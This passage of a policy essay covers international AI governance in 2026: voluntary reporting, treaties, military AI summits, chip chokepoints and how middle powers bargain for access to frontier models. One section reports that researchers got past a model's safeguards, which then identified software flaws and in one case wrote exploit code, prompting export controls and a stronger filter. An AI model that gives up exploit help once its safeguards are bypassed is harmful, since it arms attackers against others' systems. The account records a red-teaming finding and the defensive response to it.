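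The questionnaire's 39 questions cover topics such as risk assessment, security, incident management and labels for AI-made content. Each organisation's answers ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some answered with links to their own web pages, which they can change later.

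Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" When asked about red teaming this way, a company can truthfully answer yes whether it hired three testers for a day or thirty for a month. A hospital comparing two suppliers would learn that both have a process, but very little about which process works.

The OECD publishes and analyses the answers, but nobody checks them. The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what they found.

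The second version of the questionnaire, from May 2026, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. But the OECD still does not ask a company which AI risks it faces or which safeguards address each risk, as *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out, so a company could submit a complete report without naming any risks.

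Japan turned a summit text into a regular reporting exercise that large developers take part in. Some participants say it helped them find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. There is no published example of a developer changing a model because of it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a supplier's favour when they buy AI. Japan could try this first, since it already has purchasing rules that suppliers follow closely.

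### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can block a demanding rule. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which ministers endorsed in February 2024, is voluntary. It advises companies to assign responsibility for AI internally, decide how much human involvement each use needs, manage data and models carefully, and communicate with customers. For example, a shop might let an algorithm recommend shoes without review but have an employee confirm any decision to refuse a refund. ASEAN added a guide to generative AI in 2025.

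Singapore's earlier framework shaped much of the guide. The guide imposes no reporting duties, and no regional body checks whether companies follow it. The lack of duties probably made it easier for governments with very different resources to agree.

When Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, it tried to make the cooperation more permanent by promoting an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi panel that discussion of AI risks had to survive changes of government. He also wanted enforcement capacity, so that standards would not be merely "strong on paper". Regulators could come to use the network to compare scams or faulty chatbots, but it has not yet published results showing that they do.

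### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states. They negotiated its Framework Convention, still the only binding treaty on AI, with the EU and 11 other states. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), the 11 states were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See.

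The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only five of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

A state expresses support for the treaty by signing it, but accepts its duties by ratifying it. By October 2026 the EU was the only signatory to have ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Once these conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth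 ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

Even then, the convention might have little effect on what developers do. Parties have to address the risks from private companies, but they may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU says it will implement the convention for companies through the AI Act, which already applies to them. The convention will matter more in countries that have no such law, because ratification would give their governments a reason to write one. The convention does not cover national defence.

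### The UN and the countries left out

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in efforts to govern AI internationally, though it sees hopeful signs in India's summit and in the AI initiatives of Brazil and South Africa at the G20. Participation in the instruments above mostly supports this criticism. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and none of the first 24 Hiroshima reports came from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

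The rules partly determine who takes part. An organisation can file a Hiroshima report only if it is based in an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that has accepted the OECD's AI principles. Cormann put the number of adherents to those principles at 50. Any country with a national standards body can seek a seat in ISO, but it has to pay for somebody to attend. Singapore organised training for standards officials alongside the April meeting, including a workshop for 15 countries. The training may improve officials' knowledge, but those from countries such as Ghana will still need travel funding next year.

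The United Nations is the obvious forum for including every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The United States has resisted. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. There, Singapore's digital minister described her country's work with ISO and IEC, its AI laws and its meetings of safety researchers (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). She hoped the Dialogue could become a "community of AI gardeners". A minister from a country outside the G7 and the OECD can use the Dialogue to present a rule or a problem to every other government. But the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and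 a speech there influences policy only if another government adopts the idea.

### Could national bans become international red lines?

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would never permit. In September 2025, campaigners asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but no treaty has followed. If many countries already had similar bans, diplomats could simply collect them into a treaty.

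This might work for some uses of AI. Most of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped forbid a use, such as making a fake video of an election candidate. Governments that already punish the same conduct could agree to help one another investigate it.

The 127 prohibitions barely address the most serious dangers. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other laws fill part of this gap. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons oblige their parties to outlaw such weapons however people make them. Most countries also punish hacking, so a person who uses a chatbot to attack a power station there commits a crime even without an AI law.

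But such laws mostly apply after somebody has tried to do harm. They give a government little basis for acting against a developer whose general-purpose model would help many attackers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for example, covers the sale of programs designed mainly for committing computer crimes. A model that can break into networks but also writes poetry and fixes software would be hard to fit into that category.

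A ban on a capability would allow earlier action than a ban on a harmful outcome, but it would require a test and a limit. Suppose 4 of 100 untrained volunteers can find a serious flaw in a practice network within a day, and 12 of 100 can do so with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, yet 88 volunteers still failed. Governments would have to decide whether that exceeds the limit, and somebody would have to run the test on each new model before release. A ban on a harmful outcome would avoid the test, but a regulator usually can't establish the outcome until the harm has happened.

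Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill such gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to forbid. This seems sensible, and weapons law offers a precedent. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each about two years before other countries adopted a treaty. But Belgium could remove mines from its own army, whereas a price-taker state that banned a dangerous capability could keep the model out of its ministries, and perhaps its market, without changing what the developer built.

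None of the 127 prohibitions deals with armed forces either, because the study excluded military law. The EU's AI Act also exempts military uses. Diplomats who want limits on military AI have therefore had to start elsewhere.

### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. More than 50 countries endorsed a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States supported both texts, while China supported only the first.

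The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed its 20 principles that week, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The United States and China did not sign. By July, the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 states. India, Israel and Russia are also missing from the list.

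The principles were modest, and a defence ministry could endorse all of them without cancelling any weapons. They affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States should share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

Relations between governments probably mattered more than the wording. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported delegates saying that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The United States had also been expected to take a smaller part. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* predicted before the summit that it would not actively drive the discussions.

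Governments avoided the harder proposals in advance. An expert commission that grew out of the summits had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the Spanish text contains none of these. Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, could endorse the result. But when the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear risk, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

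The Netherlands and South Korea have taken some of the summits' ideas to the UN, where they sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Working through the UN reaches countries that never came to a REAIM summit. It also does not depend on finding another host, which is useful because nobody had offered to hold a fourth summit when the third ended. The two sponsors' influence is easy to see in the resolutions but much harder to see in what armies buy or how they fight.

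### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

Austria has pursued a narrower and more ambitious aim: binding law on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That forum decides by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

The General Assembly votes by majority. Austria led its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second, in 2024, passed by 166 to three and led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where countries that rarely attend the Geneva talks could take part. That November, 156 states supported the next version in a committee vote. The United States, which had voted for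 the first resolution, joined Russia in opposing this one.

Austria has therefore kept the subject under discussion and put most of the world's governments on record. The Secretary-General had urged them to conclude a treaty by 2026, but they have not. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to little. Some of the 156 states that voted in favour would probably hesitate to join a treaty that banned a drone their own army wanted.

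If the consensus forum fails, supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the great powers. Smaller states have done that twice before.

### What the landmine and cluster-munition treaties changed

In October 1996, after consensus talks had produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines, Canada invited other governments to return later to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it. Norway began a similar process in February 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs don't explode until a civilian touches them. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

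The best evidence that the treaty affected countries that stayed out comes from the trade in anti-personnel mines. Open sales between states had almost stopped by the early 2000s. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and about a dozen still did or kept the right to. The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had already banned its own exports in 1992.

Some companies also stopped making these weapons. Singapore signed neither treaty, but in 2015 its main arms manufacturer, ST Engineering, said it no longer made mines or cluster munitions. The Norwegian state pension fund had excluded the company years earlier because it made mines. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for foreign sales. In both cases the treaties had made a small line of business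 awkward for customers, investors or politicians.

The effect on how great powers fight was weaker. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. But in 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2024 it approved sending mines as well. Russia has used both heavily in the war.

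The war has also weakened the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026, saying they needed mines to deter Russia. A norm that the strongest armies reject can evidently lose support quickly when its members feel threatened by a neighbour.

### Why AI may be harder

Inspectors can count mines and cluster munitions, and engineers can destroy them. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. By contrast, two drones may look identical even if only one requires a pilot's approval before it fires. An army could remove that requirement overnight with a software update and restore it before an inspection.

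The great powers also had less to lose from a ban on mines than they would from limits on military AI. American generals could usually do without mines, but many governments now think that AI will decide future wars. A frontier developer could refuse to supply a particular military use, but it cannot drop its main model the way Textron could drop one product and keep making helicopters. When campaigners against mines showed photographs of children who had lost legs, the public understood at once what had caused the injuries. But after a strike in which software helped choose the target, investigators may struggle to establish whether the software, the data or an officer made the mistake.

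Price-taker states have real influence over autonomous weapons because Turkey, South Korea and Ukraine build drones and many others buy them. A treaty among such countries could change their own arsenals and shrink the market for other countries' drones. Buyers could require drones to record who approved each strike, and an exporter might then fit the same recorder for all its customers. Singapore and South Korea would be awkward leaders for such a treaty because neither has joined the bans on mines or cluster munitions, though both have endorsed the principles for responsible military AI.

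## Bargaining power and the risk of losing access

South Korea can bargain over military drones because it builds them. It also makes much of the memory in AI chips, and other countries supply inputs to frontier AI that American developers would struggle to replace. Developers have reason to listen to such a country's concerns about their models, even if it buys little from them, so it is no longer purely a price-taker.

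TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* explains that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for the power to cut someone off from a hub that everyone uses. A government can use that power only if it can withstand the harm to itself and no stronger government can stop it.

### What other countries can withhold or offer

| Source of leverage | Main holder | Threat or offer | Cost to the holder |
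|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | The Netherlands, home of ASML | Withhold machines and servicing | Lost sales and American retaliation |
| Manufacture of AI chips | Taiwan, home of TSMC | Delay or refuse exports | Damage to its main industry and to American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung | Delay or refuse exports | Customers look for other suppliers |
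| Sites and energy for data centres | The UAE, Norway, Malaysia and others | Approve or refuse projects | Investment goes to another host |
| Pooled purchasing | Any group of sizeable buyers | Buy only models that meet a shared condition | Members may go without the best model |
| A jointly built model | Nobody yet | Stop relying on American models | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. At the US government's urging, the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for some older types. Using the same power against American developers would be much harder. ASML sells to chipmakers, so TSMC and Samsung would suffer first, and the machines they already own would keep running for a while. The machines also contain American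 parts, which the US government could withhold in retaliation.

In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of the capital, but suspended them within days. Threatening the United States would be far more dangerous, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China. That threat will also weaken as TSMC expands its production of advanced chips in Arizona.

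If South Korea restricted memory exports, its customers would probably find other suppliers and develop some substitutes at home, as Korean companies did after Japan tightened controls in 2019 on exports of three chemicals they needed to make chips and screens. Japan lifted the last of those controls in 2023. American memory buyers already have a domestic supplier in Micron, although it could not quickly replace both Samsung and SK Hynix.

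A country that hosts data centres may not gain bargaining power once they are built, even though the owner cannot move the building, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and the United States controls the supply of new ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule should stop restricted customers from using American chips remotely through third countries.

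The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. A Malaysian firm building a data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence that an American cloud company next door may not need. Singapore is on the list despite years of careful conduct, which is awkward for its strategy of being a "trusted node".

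The UAE has used its land and energy to obtain chips, but it had to make security promises in return. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements.

Vaccines are the best precedent for pooled purchasing. UN agencies buy them for many poorer countries and generally choose only those that the World Health Organization has checked. Manufacturers accept factory inspections to win these orders. No group of governments yet buys AI this way, but the invented example of seven small markets with one rule shows why a developer might respond. However, vaccine buyers often have several good alternatives, while a group that refused the best AI model might have to use a weaker one for months. A ministry worried about hackers could find that hard to accept.

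No government is publicly known to have used any of these sources of leverage to make a frontier developer accept a safety commitment it did not want. The closest case is probably a non-binding memorandum that Britain and OpenAI signed in July 2025. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British data centres and to share more technical information about its models' capabilities and security risks. Both sides wanted the agreement, so it shows little about what Britain could have demanded.

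### How Washington cut off foreign users

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to use for defence. The White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

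A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence to provide the models to anyone abroad or to foreigners in the United States. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

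The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interferes with harmless coding requests more often. It promised US agencies expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

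The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had already received approval to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but foreign partners had to wait longer.

The order shows how much more power a developer's home government has than a price-taker state, which could not have switched off Fable 5 worldwide. Within eighteen days, Washington got the developer to change a safeguard for users everywhere and promise early access. The British institute had also won improvements to safeguards, but only from companies that had invited it to look for faults.

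### Getting access for cyber defence

Governments outside the United States wanted Mythos because it could find flaws in their banks and power grids before attackers did. Many had to deal with the US government as well as Anthropic. In May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, probably told Japan's three largest banks at a meeting in Japan that they would get access (Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei). In June, the Japanese finance minister confirmed that the government and several financial institutions were among the new partners, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

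India's IT ministry had reportedly talked to the US administration for nearly two months, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. The new partners also included the Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a Financial Times report cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Anthropic said it chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, so the Korean companies may have been chosen for that reason rather than for their chips.

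The European Union had more difficulty getting access. In May Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU would ensure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were also demanding access. At the end of May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

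For months, ENISA confirmed only that talks were taking place. The two sides first had to agree on secure arrangements, and then the American controls delayed access further. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after the model's release to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). It could use the model only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

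The AI Office's powers took effect about five weeks before the Commission confirmed this access. The timing is consistent with the idea that the threat of enforcement helped, but Anthropic had already made its offer in May, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls the case one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as designed. That seems too generous, because nobody knows whether the Act contributed to the access.

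Competition between developers may have helped the EU more. OpenAI offered the Commission a cybersecurity model in May, while Anthropic was still hesitating, and in September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. A second American supplier gives a buyer an alternative if one company refuses, but it offers little protection against the US government, which also made OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

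In July the Trump administration began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases. By October the administration had an unpublished framework for frontier models, and it was unclear whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A foreign minister who wants to bargain for access therefore cannot know exactly what the rules are.

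### Why dependence weakens a threat to regulate

After the June order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He was talking about losing a useful product, but a country with one option is also in a weak position to enforce its own rules.

Suppose a government values enforcing a safety rule against an American developer at 20 and values access to American models at 100. If officials see a 10 percent chance that enforcement will lead to a cut-off, the expected loss is 10 and enforcement is worthwhile. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 30, and they will probably drop the case. A replacement model can strengthen the regulator even if it isn't as good as the American one. Suppose the country has prepared an open-weight model that would reduce the loss from a cut-off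 to 40. Even at 30 percent, the expected loss is then 12, and enforcement is worthwhile again.

As more hospitals and banks in a country adopt an American model, the developer would lose more income by leaving, but the country would also suffer more from losing access. For a small economy, the second effect is probably much larger, because a developer can replace its customers in Estonia far more easily than Estonian hospitals can replace the developer.

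There is no evidence that Washington has cut off a country's access to punish it for regulating AI. The June order applied to all foreigners and followed a report about a jailbreak. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Officials in other countries now have to consider that power when they estimate their risk of losing access.

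In July, while the EU was seeking access to Mythos, Regnier said that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Commission later questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about the summer's incidents despite wanting access, although a fine or a withdrawal would be a better test of its resolve. The EU's July plan for AI cybersecurity consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

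### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best response to this dependence varies with how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an October 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues, describes four possible futures based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
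|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, the best models are hard to copy and have dangerous military uses, so the US government has strong reasons to keep them from foreigners. A country does best in this scenario if it supplies something the United States cannot easily replace. In the opposite scenario, where progress is slow and alternatives are nearly as good, losing access would do little harm. A government could then concentrate on using AI in its clinics and tax offices, as Leicht and Ball recommend.

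Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are partly connected. An open model that trails the leader by three months is nearly as good if AI improves slowly. If AI improves very quickly, the same lag could determine whether a defender finds a flaw before an attacker does.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think that supply chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are most dangerous for middle powers. Developing one makes sense for a country like South Korea or Japan, which can build on industries it already has. Kenya would need many years and a great deal of money to create a chokepoint, and could easily choose the wrong one. For countries like Kenya, their advice to keep options open and gather information is more useful.

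### Cooperation, backups and a shared model

Two think tanks put more weight on countries acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve "meaningful technological agency" by cooperating. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should lead this cooperation. Both papers are mainly about preserving choice, but a good choice of suppliers would not necessarily give countries a say in how those suppliers test their models.

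Under a more modest strategy, called "managed dependence" in Australia, a country continues to use foreign models but prepares for interruptions, for instance by spreading its contracts among suppliers and keeping an open-weight model ready on its own computers. Most governments can afford this. It would also reduce the harm from a cut-off in the calculation above, which could make a regulator bolder.

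Building a frontier model together would be far more ambitious. Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to do this and estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of their interview. Ten countries splitting the cost equally would each pay $12.5 billion a year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, proposes a similar project in which countries other than the two leaders would pool their money, talent and computing power.

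A joint developer would let its members decide how a frontier model is trained and tested, which no price-taker state can do. Its members could also regulate American companies with less fear of losing access to their models. But the project would need enormous numbers of AI chips, most of them American designs that the US government can withhold. The project could also make the AI race less safe. If the joint model fell six months behind, the governments paying for it might be tempted to skip tests, just as private investors might.

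### A coalition to demand a halt

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to use their leverage to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They propose an agreement to prevent anyone from building it, which could begin without the United States or China. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the agreement, and would increase the penalties if those countries kept trying to build it.

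Leicht objects that every member would gain by defecting. To see why, suppose that ten countries can force a halt if at least eight of them withhold chips, machines and data-centre sites. A halt is worth 10 to each country, whether or not that country helped to force it. Withholding costs a country 4 in lost trade. A country that defects avoids this loss and gets a deal with Washington worth 3.

| How many of the other nine withhold | This country withholds | This country breaks ranks |
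|---|---|---|
| Eight or nine | 6 | 13 |
| Exactly seven | 6 | 3 |
| Six or fewer | −4 | 3 |

Each country gets 6 if all ten withhold, but only 3 if none do. Even so, a country gains 7 by leaving, whether it expects the halt to succeed without it or to fail anyway. It does better to stay only when exactly seven others withhold, because its own decision then determines whether the halt succeeds.

Leicht's objection is strong, but it applies less well to an irreplaceable country. If a halt were impossible without Taiwan, Taiwan could not leave and still benefit from one. Washington would then have good reason to offer Taiwan much more than 3, and Taiwan would do better to accept any deal worth more than 6.

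The proposal's penalties are meant to solve this problem. In the example, a penalty above 7 would keep every country in the coalition. Eight countries might be able to impose that on two defectors, but three countries could hardly impose it on seven. The coalition would therefore be least able to enforce the penalty at the start, when it most needed to keep its members.

The example also assumes that all ten governments believe a halt is worth 10 to them. A government that sees superintelligence as distant, or mainly as an economic opportunity, might value a halt at 2, and would then break ranks in every row of the table. Campaigners would have to change such a government's view of the danger before any system of penalties could work.

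### Leverage for access and leverage for safety

Governments have so far used their leverage mostly to obtain chips, investment and access. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expected great powers to offer exclusive access to AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that middle powers seek a similar trade, helping the United States beat China in return for assured access to frontier AI. It acknowledges that ensuring continued access is the difficult part.

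In June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was still blocking their access to Mythos. The controls ended soon afterwards, but no report connects the two, and Washington gave no public guarantee against another cut-off. If Europe's cooperation was worth something to Washington, European leaders seem to have given it without getting a firm promise in return.

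Using leverage to gain access to AI can conflict with using it to improve safety. A government that has promised data-centre sites in return for chips can't easily threaten to withhold those sites over poor testing. If it earns income from data centres, it also has a reason to want more AI built. A government that has spent months demanding a dangerous model for its banks is in a weak position to argue that the developer should not have built it.

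In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warned that countries with a weak position in the AI economy might try to slow AI progress. Some safety advocates would welcome a slowdown, but developers and American officials could then dismiss a sincere safety demand from such a country as an attempt to protect its economy.

The two aims fit together best when the access is for testing. ENISA can use Mythos 5 to protect European networks and, in the process, learn what the model can do to them. But permission to test one version does not extend to the next, as ENISA and the British institute both found with Mythos 5.1. A government that still has sites or memory chips to offer could ask for a contract that lets its institute test every later version before release. This arrangement would cost the developer much less than retraining a model, although Washington might still have to approve it.
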